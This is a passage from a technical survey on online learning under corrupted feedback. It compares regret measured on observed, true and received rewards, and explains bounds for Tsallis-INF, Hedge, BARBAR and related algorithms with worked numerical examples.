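The D outside the root remains in both bounds. Tsuchiya and colleagues see this as an incentive to follow the algorithm, because a player's bound grows linearly with its own deviations but only with the square root of its opponent's. The same pattern holds in their bounds for games with more players, which use swap regret. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with some other action. Corruption of a player's observed utilities adds a linear term when regret is measured on true utilities, but appears only under roots when regret is measured on observed ones.

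A designer who wants to find a Nash equilibrium of the original game needs to measure regret on the true utilities, even if nobody collects those payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. By a standard result that the paper uses, the players' average strategies are within a margin of such an equilibrium equal to the sum of their two regrets divided by the number of rounds. This margin applies to the original game only if the regrets are computed from the original payoffs.

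### Customers who behave irrationally

In contextual pricing, a seller sees a description of an item, posts a price and learns only whether the customer bought. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a platform that prices holiday apartments from features such as location and cleanliness. Each customer's true value for an apartment is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. Most customers buy when the price is at most that value. An irrational customer instead acts on a different, perceived value, which an adversary may choose. C is the number of irrational customers.

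Krishnamurthy and colleagues choose the loss according to the seller's goal. If the goal is revenue, they use the pricing loss, which is the customer's perceived value minus the price if the customer buys, and the whole perceived value otherwise. If the goal is to estimate the weights, they use a loss based on the true value, such as the distance between the price and the true value. An irrational purchase can therefore bring in real revenue while being misleading evidence about the weights.

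*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) also mentions buyers who act irrationally or strategically, but it models the corruption as a false sale signal. Regret depends only on the true value and the price. It is the true value minus the price if the price is at most the true value, and the whole true value otherwise.

| Price | Perceived value | Sale | Pricing loss | Distance from true value | Regret on true values |
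|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the seller collected 0.7, more than a rational customer would have paid, but regret on true values counts the round as a lost sale. In the second row, the seller earned nothing, but the same measure counts a sale at 0.5. Both scores would be correct if the customers had behaved normally and the booking system had recorded the sales wrongly. The pricing loss is the better measure when the customers really did buy or refuse.

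The theorem is still useful for irrational customers. Both scores compare the seller with one who gets the full value from every customer, so they can differ by at most 1 per irrational customer, and by at most C in total. With d features and a known limit on C, Castiglioni and Stradi prove a regret bound of order

Cd + d² log T

This bound already contains a term at least as large as C, so a bound of the same order holds for the pricing loss. An irrational customer's decision is also one way the adversary may falsify the sale signal. For sellers who do not know C, a randomized version adds a term of order d log² T, and the paper proves that some log² T term is necessary for a high-probability guarantee whose corruption term is of order C.

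### Experts who make mistakes

In online inverse linear optimization, a learner tries to make the same choices as an expert without being told what the expert values. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chose. The attending physician has a fixed criterion that weighs, for example, effectiveness against side effects. The resident is scored on how much the two choices differ in value under that criterion.

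When the attending physician chooses badly by this criterion, only the comparator is in question. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) uses the expert's actual choice as the comparator, not the best available one. Cai and colleagues instead count the loss only on rounds with legitimate feedback, in a geometric problem to which the treatment problem reduces. In terms of treatments, a round is corrupted when the attending physician's choice is worse, by the physician's own criterion, than the resident's recommendation.

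Suppose three patients each have treatments worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 by that criterion.

| Patient | Attending physician's choice | Resident's choice | Against the actual choice | Against the best choice | Legitimate rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Comparing the resident's choices with the attending physician's actual choices shows whether the resident did as well as the physician did in practice. But the physician's mistake with patient 2 can then cancel the resident's mistake with patient 1, just as a bot's visits can cancel losses on genuine visitors. Counting only legitimate rounds prevents this because no round can contribute a negative amount. Counting this way is still more lenient than comparing with the best choice. The physician's choice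 for patient 3 was also a mistake, but it was better than the resident's, so the round counts as legitimate and the resident loses 0.3 instead of 0.6.

The papers also measure corruption differently. The other 2026 paper counts non-optimal choices, of which there are two here. Cai and colleagues add up the sizes of the violations, so patient 3 contributes nothing. Their bound, of order d + C, is therefore not directly comparable with the other paper's, of order (C + 1) d log d. Cai and colleagues allow any set of options but need an upper limit on C in advance. The other algorithm works without that limit but requires the options to have a particular combinatorial structure.

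Without corruption in their sense, Cai and colleagues don't need the expert to be optimal. Their bound of order d holds against the expert's actual choices, provided each is at least as good as the learner's recommendation.

### When the corruption is partly real

Building work and fake reviews can affect the same restaurant. The standard model has only two rewards for each arm, true and observed, and neither is what the platform receives in this case. It needs a third, the received reward eₜ(a): what arm a would actually have brought the designer in round t. C then splits into

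outcome corruption: Cₒ = Σₜ maxₐ |eₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

measurement corruption: Cₘ = Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − eₜ(a)|

The designer should compute regret from the received rewards. Suppose 10,000 diners normally rate restaurant A at 0.8 and restaurant B at 0.5. For 1,000 of them, building work lowers the real value of A to 0.4. For another 200, fake reviews make A's rating 0, although the diners there are as happy as ever. The total corruption is then Cₒ = 400 for real outcomes and Cₘ = 160 for measurements. If a platform recommends B to these 1,200 diners and A to everyone else, its regret relative to always recommending A is −40 under received rewards, −200 under observed ratings and 360 under uncorrupted rewards.

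| Rewards used | During building work | During fake reviews | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (true) | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Received | −100 | 60 | −40 |
| Observed | −100 | −100 | −200 |

The platform was right to avoid the noise and wrong to believe the reviews, and only the received rewards show both.

To convert a bound, apply the 2C inequality to the received and observed rewards. Their difference in regret is at most 2Cₘ, because the building work affects both equally. The Tsallis-INF bound on observed-reward pseudo-regret, S + √(S × C), therefore becomes

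S + √(S × C) + 2Cₘ

Here S is about 31 and C is 560, so the bound, ignoring constants, is about 160 on observed rewards and about 480 on received rewards. Treating the building work as false data would raise the bound on received rewards to about 1,280. The split matters because only the measurement part of the corruption has to be added outside the square root. Similarly, in the bounds of Tsuchiya and colleagues, only a player's own corrupted observations add a linear term when regret is measured in true utilities instead.

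The two parts have to be measured separately because they can cancel. Suppose building work lowers A's real value to 0.4 for 8,000 diners, while the owner's fake praise keeps its rating at 0.8. The true and observed rewards are identical, so C = 0. But A actually delivers a total of 4,800 and B delivers 5,000, so a platform that always recommends A has regret 200 on received rewards. Any guarantee stated in terms of C would be the same as for an uncorrupted problem, even though Cₘ = 3,200.

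### The case for observed rewards

A designer who measures regret against true rewards has to decide what those rewards are. This is easy if a clerk has mistyped a digit, but harder if a customer pays more than a pricing model predicts, because the customer may be irrational or the model may be wrong. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that a linear model may not describe customers' values exactly. Observed-reward regret doesn't require anyone to decide which rounds were corrupted. It is defined for any table of rewards, whether or not the rewards ever followed a fixed distribution.

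In prediction with expert advice, anyone with the log can add up each expert's observed losses and compute the realized regret. Computing true-reward regret requires a separate table of uncorrupted losses, which usually doesn't exist.

More data may not reveal an arm's true mean reward. *CRIMED* proves that, under its model of unbounded corruption, nobody can construct a confidence interval for that mean without knowing a limit on how often corruption occurs. Even with a known limit, no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true mean under arbitrary corruption. A designer can therefore prove a bound on true-reward regret under assumptions about the corruption but be unable to check from the log whether the regret was actually small.

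This argument is strongest when nobody can separate genuine rewards from false ones, and weaker when there is outside evidence. A site that later identifies its bots, or a hospital that can re-examine its patients, can recover at least some of the true rewards. The computational advantage is also smaller in a bandit problem than with expert advice, because the log contains only the rewards of the arms the learner played, so the comparator's observed total must be estimated. If the learner randomizes and records its probabilities, it can use the same kind of estimate as Exp3. When the adversary acts before the learner draws its arm, this estimate of each arm's observed total is unbiased, though noisy for arms that the learner rarely plays.

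## Scoring on observed rewards turns corruption into an adversarial bandit problem

Observed-reward regret depends only on the corrupted rewards, which are the only rewards the learner sees. Suppose a bot changes some of the honest visitors' clicks on one website, while an adversary invents every reward on another. If the observed rewards are the same, both websites have the same data and the same regret.

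The corrupted problem is therefore a special case of an adversarial bandit, in which the adversary sets the rewards based partly on the uncorrupted random draws. Any guarantee for adversarial bandits also holds for the corrupted reward sequence.

The reduction to an adversarial bandit requires the adversary to fix the rewards before the learner draws its arm. Exp3's loss estimates rely on this order. If an arm has loss 0.6 and the learner draws it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 when the learner draws the arm and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The average equals the true loss because the loss is 0.6 whether or not the learner draws the arm. Under targeted corruption, the adversary can make the loss depend on the draw, so the reduction fails.

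With the usual order of moves, Exp3 has observed-reward pseudo-regret of at most √(2KT ln K) at any corruption level, including C = T. For two advertisements and 10,000 visitors, this bound is about 167 clicks, whether the bot interferes with none of the visits or all of them. Exp3 needs T in advance to achieve this bound. Zimmert and Seldin prove a bound of 2√(KT ln K) + 1 for a version that doesn't, and a bound of 4√(KT) + 1, without the logarithm, for their own algorithm, Tsallis-INF. These bounds don't apply to regret measured on true rewards, which can be larger by up to 2C.

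A guarantee that ignores C is weaker than necessary when C is small, because a stochastic bandit allows regret of order log T. Early algorithms designed for both stochastic and adversarial rewards started with a stochastic method, tested whether the rewards were stochastic as they played, and switched permanently to an adversarial method if a test failed. Ito points out that good guarantees in the purely stochastic and purely adversarial settings don't necessarily provide a useful one in between.

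### The self-bounding constraint

Zimmert and Seldin fill this space with a single inequality. Let N(a) be the expected number of times the learner plays arm a, and let Δ(a) be the arm's true gap. An environment satisfies a self-bounding constraint with constant M if, for any learner,

observed-reward pseudo-regret ≥ Σₐ Δ(a) N(a) − M

The inequality has to hold only at the end of the game. In an ordinary stochastic bandit it holds with M = 0, because pseudo-regret equals the sum on the right. With corruption, it holds with M = 2C.

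1. Observed-reward pseudo-regret uses the best arm on observed rewards as its comparator. Replacing this arm with the truly best arm can only lower the regret.
2. Against the same comparator, observed-reward and true-reward pseudo-regret differ by at most 2C.
3. True-reward pseudo-regret against the truly best arm is exactly Σₐ Δ(a) N(a).

The factor of 2 is necessary. In the earlier example with C = 500, true-reward regret was 300 and observed-reward regret was −700, which is exactly 300 − 2C.

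The constant can also be much smaller than 2C. If the adversary lowers every arm by the same amount, the differences between arms don't change and the constraint holds with M = 0. Zimmert and Seldin tested algorithms in such an environment. The best arm's mean loss alternated between 0 and 1 − Δ, the other arms' mean loss was always higher by Δ, and each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. Over 10 million rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard stochastic method, had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. Stochastic algorithms can therefore fail even when the gaps never change, because they compare averages collected at different times.

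### From the constraint to a square root of C

Tsallis-INF belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader, which also includes Exp3. In each round, these algorithms choose the distribution with the lowest estimated total loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few arms. Their penalties differ. In the simplest version of Tsallis-INF, the penalty produces the probabilities

pₜ(a) = t / (L(a) − x)²

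where L(a) is the arm's estimated total loss and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the best arm already has nearly all the probability, its own L − x is about √t. An arm with gap Δ has a total loss about Δt higher, so its probability is roughly t / (Δt)² = 1 / (Δ²t). Over T rounds, that makes about log T / Δ² plays, each costing Δ, which gives the log T / Δ of a good stochastic algorithm. The algorithm explores at this rate without knowing Δ. The calculation is only a sketch because the estimates are noisy, and the proof avoids having to show that they are accurate.

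The proof starts with a regret bound that holds for any rewards. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, write it as

observed-reward pseudo-regret ≤ B Σₐ Σₜ √(pₜ(a) / t) + a remainder of order K log T

Here pₜ(a) is the average probability of playing arm a in round t, the sum over arms excludes the best one, and B is 5/4 for a version of the algorithm with less noisy loss estimates. R is the observed-reward pseudo-regret, Y is the true-reward pseudo-regret Σₐ Δ(a) N(a), and S is, as before, the sum of log T / Δ(a) over the inferior arms. If we drop the remainder and round 1 + log T to log T, the bound follows in four steps.

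1. For each arm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σₜ √(pₜ(a) / t) ≤ √(N(a) × Σₜ 1/t). The last sum is about log T, so R ≤ B Σₐ √(N(a) log T).
2. Each term is the product of √(log T / Δ(a)) and √(Δ(a) N(a)). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time over the arms, gives R ≤ B √(S × Y).
3. The self-bounding constraint gives Y ≤ R + 2C.
4. Together these give R² ≤ B²S (R + 2C), and solving for R gives R ≤ B²S + B √(2SC).

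The remainder doesn't change the order, because S is at least (K − 1) log T. With one inferior arm, the result is of order

log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ)

The square root comes from Step 2, which limits observed-reward regret to the order of √(S × true-reward regret). Even if corruption raises true-reward regret to order C, observed-reward regret is at most of order √(SC).

Zimmert and Seldin combine the same two inequalities differently. For any λ between 0 and 1, they write R as (1 + λ)R − λR. They apply the upper bound to the first part and the self-bounding constraint to the second, which leaves at most this much for each arm and round:

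2B √(pₜ(a) / t) − λ Δ(a) pₜ(a)

For any probability, this is at most B² / (λ Δ(a) t). Summing over rounds and arms gives B²S / λ + 2λC. The analysis uses λ = 1 for small C. For large C, it uses λ proportional to √(S / C), which balances the two terms. The algorithm never uses λ, so it doesn't require C or the gaps as input.

The proof requires a single truly best arm because it can leave only one arm out of the sum. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that the algorithm itself doesn't need this. They tested one inferior arm alongside a growing number of best arms, and regret did not increase. Ito reports that his separate 2021 analysis gives similar bounds with several best arms.

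### Large amounts of corruption

Masoudian and Seldin noticed that the λ argument overcharges early rounds. The probability that maximizes the expression above is B² / (λ² Δ(a)² t), which is larger than 1 when t is small. They require the probabilities to add up to no more than 1 and choose λ and the probabilities together. Early rounds then cost less, and the sum of 1/t effectively starts at a later round T₀ instead of at round 1. This replaces log T with log(T / T₀). When C is large, T₀ is of order C / Δ for two arms, and the corruption term becomes

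√( (C / Δ) × log(ΔT / C) )

where the logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. For K arms, 1/Δ becomes the sum of 1/Δ(a), and T becomes (K − 1)T inside the logarithm.

The bounds below are for arms with means 0.8 and 0.5 over a million rounds. They omit constant factors, so they indicate growth rates, not how much regret to expect.

| C | Zimmert and Seldin | Masoudian and Seldin | Bound for any rewards, √((K − 1)T) |
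|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 38 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 261 | 176 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 725 | 375 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,192 | 643 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 3,763 | 1,038 | 1,000 |

The older bound exceeds the general adversarial bound from about C = 20,000 onwards. The refined bound reaches the adversarial bound only at about C = 300,000, so a single formula covers the range from stochastic to adversarial. It improves on the older bound by a factor of √(log T / log(T/C)). Masoudian and Seldin also prove the refinement for any algorithm whose regret has an upper bound of the same form, such as Jin and Luo's algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning.

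Some kinds of heavy corruption cause less regret than these bounds allow. Seldin and Slivkins studied an adversary that can change a number of observations proportional to the length of the game, but too few to reduce any gap by more than half. They proved a regret bound for this case that grows only as a power of log T. The self-bounding analysis gives only a bound of order √T, because C grows in proportion to T. Zimmert and Seldin leave open whether Tsallis-INF can do better.

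### Prediction with expert advice and Ito's lower bounds

With full feedback, even the log T disappears. Ito analyzes Hedge, the multiplicative weights method that Amir and colleagues studied, with a learning rate of √(8 log N / t) in round t. The result is an observed-reward pseudo-regret of at most

33 + 100 log N / Δ + 10 √(C log N / Δ)

In this formula, C is the constant in the self-bounding constraint, so for an adversary with corruption level C, 2C replaces C under the square root. The constants are approximate because a term of 32 log N becomes 32 between two lines of the proof, which doesn't change the order of the bound.

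The same algorithm has regret of at most √(2T log N) + log N / 8 for any losses, which is the smaller bound in short games. With 10 experts, a gap of 0.3 and no corruption, the first formula gives about 800, and the general bound stays below that until about round 139,000.

Scoring on observed losses can reveal differences between algorithms that are not visible in a bound linear in C. Follow-the-leader always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. Because it is deterministic, an adversary can give a high loss to the action it is about to pick, and doing this for C rounds causes regret of order C. According to Ito, the square-root bound is the first theoretical evidence that Hedge is more robust to corruption than follow-the-leader.

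Ito also proves that no algorithm can improve on Hedge's bound by more than a constant factor. For any algorithm, some environment with self-bounding constant C forces observed-reward pseudo-regret of at least the order of the smaller of

log N / Δ + √(C log N / Δ) and √(T log N)

In the proof, the adversary shrinks the gap without reversing it. Suppose there are N = 100 experts, the gap is Δ = 0.2 and the corruption budget is C = 1,000. The adversary reduces the gap to about 0.03 for the first 5,000 rounds. This changes the average loss by about 0.17 per round, or about 850 in total, which is within the budget. With a gap of 0.03, the learner needs about 5,000 rounds to find the best expert. It loses up to 0.03 in each of them, or about 150 in total, which is √(C log N / Δ).

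Corruption that hides the best action also reduces the regret each mistake adds on observed losses, which is why the extra regret grows only with the square root of C. On true losses, each of those mistakes would add 0.2 to the regret.

For bandits with N arms, the same construction gives a lower bound of order

N / Δ + √(CN / Δ)

or √(NT) if that is smaller. Unlike the Tsallis-INF bound, it contains no log T. Ito conjectures that the upper bound is already the best possible for algorithms that do reasonably well on every stochastic problem, and that the lower bound can be improved. Part of the difference had already disappeared at large C, where the bound of Masoudian and Seldin has log(T / C) in place of log T.

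### Why some algorithms must still lose order C

A theorem of Lykouris and colleagues appears to rule out these square-root bounds. It applies to any two-armed bandit algorithm whose pseudo-regret on every stochastic problem is at most a constant times log T / Δ, a condition Tsallis-INF meets. They prove that for any two powers of T, such as T^0.3 and T^0.4, there is some C between them and a corrupted problem on which the algorithm has observed-reward regret of order C with constant probability.

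Their proof uses the fact that such an algorithm rarely plays the arm that looks worse.

1. Let arm 1 have mean ½ − Δ and arm 2 have mean ½. The algorithm plays arm 1 at most about log T / Δ² times on average.
2. Divide the rounds between the two powers of T into stretches that run from some round C to round 3C. There are about log T of these stretches, so in at least one of them the algorithm plays arm 1 only a constant number of times on average. This stretch determines C.
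3. Now change the problem so that arm 1 is truly the better arm, with mean ½ + Δ. The adversary makes it look like ½ − Δ for the first C rounds and then stops.
4. With constant probability, the few plays of arm 1 between rounds C and 3C look the same as they would have without the change. The algorithm then behaves as before and stays with arm 2.
5. During the first C rounds, the learner gains at most about ΔC over arm 1 on observed rewards. In the next 2C rounds it loses nearly 2ΔC, and afterwards it is very unlikely to win back more than log T. Its regret is therefore about ΔC.

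The probability in step 4 is "constant" in the sense that it doesn't shrink as T grows, but it can be small. With Δ = 1/6 and an average of five plays of arm 1 in the stretch, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 1 in 2,000.

The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the regret of individual runs, while the Tsallis-INF bound concerns an average over runs. Arm 2 has higher observed rewards in the first C rounds, so a learner that plays it builds up negative regret. If Δ = 1/6 and C = 6,000, then, ignoring luck and early exploration, the learner's total observed reward is 1,000 higher than arm 1's when the adversary stops.

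| Share of runs | Rounds before the learner returns to arm 1 | Loss in those rounds | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 500 | −500 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The average regret is −350, well within any square-root bound, although one run in ten ends with regret ΔC = 1,000. The shares in the table are invented, but any algorithm that both results cover has to offset its bad runs in a similar way. The choice of comparator doesn't explain the difference, because in a long game arm 1 is almost always the best arm on observed rewards, both in hindsight and on average.

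Lykouris and colleagues also prove a version that prevents this canceling by counting negative regret as zero before averaging. The average must then be nearly as large as C on some instance, even for algorithms whose stochastic regret is slightly larger, up to nearly log² T / Δ. Their own algorithm has a guarantee for individual runs that realized regret grows at most linearly in C, apart from logarithmic factors.

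The linear guarantee is more informative about the worst likely outcome for a designer who will run the algorithm only once. The square-root bound is more useful to a company that runs the algorithm on thousands of separate advertising campaigns and cares about total revenue, because a good result in one campaign can make up for a bad result in another.

### Recent work on linear bandits

Algorithms with good guarantees for both stochastic and adversarial rewards are now usually called best-of-both-worlds algorithms. Tsuchiya and colleagues' 2025 bounds for learning in games cover regret on both observed and true utilities. Zhao and Tan bound only pseudo-regret on the corrupted loss vectors.

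In linear bandits, one action's loss provides information about the others, so even small gaps can be easy to detect. Two nearly tied actions may be vectors that point in almost the same direction, in which case a rough estimate of the hidden loss vector is enough to tell which is better. The lowest regret at which a learner can collect enough information to identify the best action is of order c* log T, where c* depends on the whole set of actions. It can be far smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Zhao and Tan give the first algorithm based only on follow-the-regularized-leader whose stochastic regret grows with c* and not with 1/Δ. With K actions in d dimensions, its regret under corruption is of order

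c* log K × log T + √(C d log K) / Δ^(129/256)

plus a term that doesn't depend on T or C. For any losses, the same algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K).

The corruption term still depends on the smallest gap Δ, and Zhao and Tan prove that c* cannot replace it. They construct problems where c* stays bounded while Δ can be arbitrarily small. For large enough C and T, every algorithm's regret on these problems is at least of order min{√(C / Δ), √T}. An adversary can hide a small gap with little corruption, even if the learner could easily have detected it without corruption. The exponent 129/256 is barely above the ½ in this lower bound, a difference of a factor of about 1.02 for Δ = 0.01.

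With infinitely many actions, there may be no smallest gap, because actions can be arbitrarily close to the best one. Zhao and Tan call a problem sharp if each action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. For sharp problems, a second algorithm has a corruption term of order √C log C.

Without sharpness, a √C guarantee can be impossible. Zhao and Tan construct a fixed problem with two-dimensional actions where every algorithm has regret at least on the order of the smaller of C^(4/3) / T^(1/3) and T^(1/3). With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, this bound is about 100, while √C is about 32. The bound is on pseudo-regret, so it still holds after averaging over good and bad runs, unlike the one in the theorem of Lykouris and colleagues.

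## Scoring on true rewards makes a loss proportional to C unavoidable

When regret is measured on observed rewards, corruption that hides the best arm also reduces the regret from missing it, which is why regret can grow with only √C. On true rewards, the loss from missing the best arm is the same as it would be without corruption. An adversary with budget C can therefore force regret of order C on any algorithm, as two short proofs show.

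### Hiding the better arm

Lykouris and colleagues use two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary shows 0 for both arms. This changes one reward by 1 per round, which uses exactly the corruption budget of C.

1. During these rounds the learner sees a 0 whatever it plays, so its choices cannot depend on which arm is better.
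2. Let q be the expected number of these rounds in which it plays arm 1. If arm 2 is the better one, the learner loses q. If arm 1 is better, it loses C − q.
3. The two losses add up to C, so in at least one of the two cases the learner loses C/2 or more.

This argument applies to every algorithm, even one that knows C and exactly what the adversary will do, whereas the theorem of Lykouris and colleagues on observed rewards covers only algorithms with nearly logarithmic stochastic regret.

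Seeing every expert's loss doesn't help the learner either. Amir and colleagues use the same construction for prediction with expert advice. Both experts' losses are 0 during the attack, so the learner can't tell them apart and again loses C/2. No algorithm can therefore improve the linear term in their bound by more than a constant factor.

Splitting the change between the two arms makes the attack last twice as long. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.8 and arm B gives 0.5, and the adversary shows 0.65 for both. Each reward moves by 0.15, so a budget of C = 800 lasts about 5,333 rounds. A learner that cannot tell the arms apart picks the wrong one half the time on average, so it loses 0.15 per round and 800 in total, equal to C. Halving the gap would halve the loss per round, but the adversary could hide the gap for twice as long, so the total would be the same.

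### Swapping the rewards

Gupta and colleagues also start from arms that pay 1 and 0. In each round, their adversary flips a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. Each swap adds 1 to the corruption, so the expected corruption is T/2. The learner sees each arm pay 1 with probability 1/2, whichever arm is truly better, so its regret averaged over the two possibilities is T/2. For C below T/2, the adversary does this only in the first 2C rounds, so the expected corruption and the average regret over those rounds are both C.

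In this construction, Exp3 can have regret of order √T on observed rewards but regret proportional to T on true rewards. Let T = 10,000, let A be the arm whose true reward is 1, and suppose the adversary swaps the rewards in 5,000 rounds. The table gives expected regret against A.

| Learner | Untouched rounds | Swapped rounds, observed rewards | Observed-reward regret | True-reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
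| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 2,500 | −2,500 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always B | 5,000 | −5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

In an untouched round, the random learner collects ½ on average and A's reward is 1. In a swapped round, the learner still collects ½ on average, but A's observed reward is 0. On observed rewards, the learner's gains over A in swapped rounds cancel its losses in untouched rounds. A's true reward is 1 in every round, so on true rewards the learner has no gains to cancel its losses.

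Every learner collects 5,000 observed reward on average in this game, because each arm shows a 1 with probability ½ regardless of the past. The better of the two observed totals is only about 40 higher on average. Exp3 therefore meets its regret bound of about 167 without learning anything, and so does a learner that always plays the worse arm.

A guarantee of order √T regret "at any corruption level" applies unchanged, even when C = T, if the observed rewards are what the designer receives, as with building work next to a restaurant. If only the measurements were wrong, the designer has to add 2C to the regret bound. For Exp3 with T = 10,000, C = 50 gives a bound of about 267, which is still useful. With C = 5,000 the bound is about 10,167, which is more than any learner can lose in 10,000 rounds. The bound for true rewards therefore stays of order √T only while C is at most of order √T.

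Switching to uncorrupted-round regret doesn't avoid the loss proportional to C. In the table, the random learner loses 2,500 on the uncorrupted rounds alone, and Gupta and colleagues note that their lower bound of order C also holds for this benchmark.

### How BARBAR keeps the loss linear

Corruption can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can protect itself by adding C/n to its uncertainty margin. Lykouris and colleagues do this in active arm elimination, and the best arm then survives with high probability. However, the wider margin increases regret even if no corruption occurs, and the guarantee fails if the true C is larger than the assumed one.

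One algorithm for unknown C runs about log T copies of arm elimination in parallel, choosing copy ℓ in each round with probability 2^(−ℓ). A copy chosen in only 1 round out of C encounters about one unit of corruption on average, so its eliminations are reliable, and when it drops an arm, every copy chosen more often must drop it too. But the rarely chosen copy needs about C times as many rounds to rule out an arm. C therefore multiplies the stochastic regret, and the bound is of order KC log² T / Δ for each inferior arm.

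Gupta and colleagues replace this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs and never drops an arm. Below, λ is of order log(K log T / δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

1. At the start, set every arm's estimated gap to 1.
2. Plan λ / (estimated gap)² plays of each arm for the coming epoch. The epoch's length N is the sum of these plans.
3. In each round of the epoch, draw an arm with probability equal to its planned plays divided by N.
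4. At the end, divide each arm's total observed reward in this epoch by its planned plays. Rewards from earlier epochs don't enter the estimate.
5. Set each arm's new estimated gap to its distance behind the leading arm, after lowering the leader's estimate by a small margin. In epoch m the estimated gap can't go below 2^(−m). Return to step 2.

The floor in step 5 gives the arm that looks best λ4^m plays in epoch m + 1, so epochs grow about fourfold without corruption. An arm that looks 0.5 worse than the leader still gets 4λ plays in every epoch, so it has a chance to recover if the adversary made it look bad.

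The random draw in step 3 limits the adversary's influence. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the adversary uses 500 units of corruption on an arm with 100 planned plays. Only about 1% of the corruption, or 5 units, falls on rounds in which the learner plays that arm, shifting the average of its 100 rewards by 0.05. If the arm had 9,000 planned plays, about 450 units would fall on those rounds and shift its average by the same 0.05. For every arm, the expected shift is at most C_m / N_m, the epoch's corruption divided by its length. Gupta and colleagues prove that with high probability the shift is at most about 2C_m / N_m. An adversary that knew in advance which 100 rounds the learner would use could corrupt all of those observations with 100 units.

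A wrong estimate in one epoch affects later epochs only through the planned plays. In the proof, its effect on the estimates shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while epochs grow by a factor of about 4, so the regret it causes roughly halves with each epoch.

To bound regret, take one inferior arm with gap Δ and consider its plays in each epoch.

- In early epochs, where 2^(−m) is at least Δ/4, the arm gets at most on the order of λ/Δ² plays, which cost λ/Δ.
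- In later epochs where the error from corruption is below Δ/32, the estimated gap is at least Δ/32. The cost is again of order λ/Δ.
- In later epochs with a larger error, the arm may get as many plays as the best arm. But its gap is then at most 32 times the error, which is of order C_m / N_m for recent corruption. Multiplied by a number of plays of order N_m, this gives a cost of order C_m. Over all epochs, the total is of order C.

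There are at most log₂ T epochs and K arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true-mean pseudo-regret is therefore at most of order

KC + Σ log T × log(K log T / δ) / Δ(a)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. If δ = 1/T, the expected regret has a log² term in place of the two logarithms. The result describes how regret grows, and the constants are too large for many real uses. Gupta and colleagues set λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂ T / δ). For 100 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 14,600, so the opening epoch, in which BARBAR plays all arms equally often, would last about 1.46 million rounds.

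### The factor K

The K in front of C arises because one burst of corruption can make all the arms look equally good. Suppose one arm gives reward 1 and the other K − 1 arms give 0. By epoch c, BARBAR plays the good arm almost all the time, and the epoch lasts about λ4^(c−1) rounds. The adversary shows 0 for the good arm throughout that epoch, so C equals the epoch's length. All K arms now look the same, so BARBAR plans λ4^c plays of each in the next epoch. It therefore plays each of the K − 1 bad arms at least on the order of C times, which gives regret of order KC.

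*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor of K by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Its algorithm, BARBAT, makes epoch c about Kλ4^(c−1) rounds long and gives the spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. An attacker now has to corrupt an epoch K times as long, and so needs K times as much corruption to do the same later damage. The spare rounds cause regret only if the arm that receives them isn't the best one. BARBAT limits this risk by lowering its allowed failure probability with each epoch.

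BARBAT, which Hu and Chen present as the answer to the question that Gupta and colleagues left open, was not the first algorithm to avoid the factor of K. Zimmert and Seldin's bound for Tsallis-INF has no such factor after conversion to true rewards, and *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists CBARBAR, an earlier variant of BARBAR, with the same order of regret as BARBAT.

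Liu and colleagues analyze SAMBA, a policy gradient algorithm, which directly adjusts its probability of playing each arm. When it gets a reward from an arm other than the current favorite, it raises that arm's probability p by αp times the reward. When it gets a reward from the favorite, it slightly lowers the other arms' probabilities. It stores only these probabilities, so a corrupted reward enters the calculation once, and genuine rewards then gradually undo its effect over a time proportional to the size of the corruption.

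The last column of the table shows the value of the corruption term for K = 100 arms, C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.1 for every inferior arm, omitting constants. All four bounds are on true-reward pseudo-regret.

| Algorithm | Corruption term | Remaining term | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR | KC | Σ log² T / Δ(a) | T known | 100,000 |
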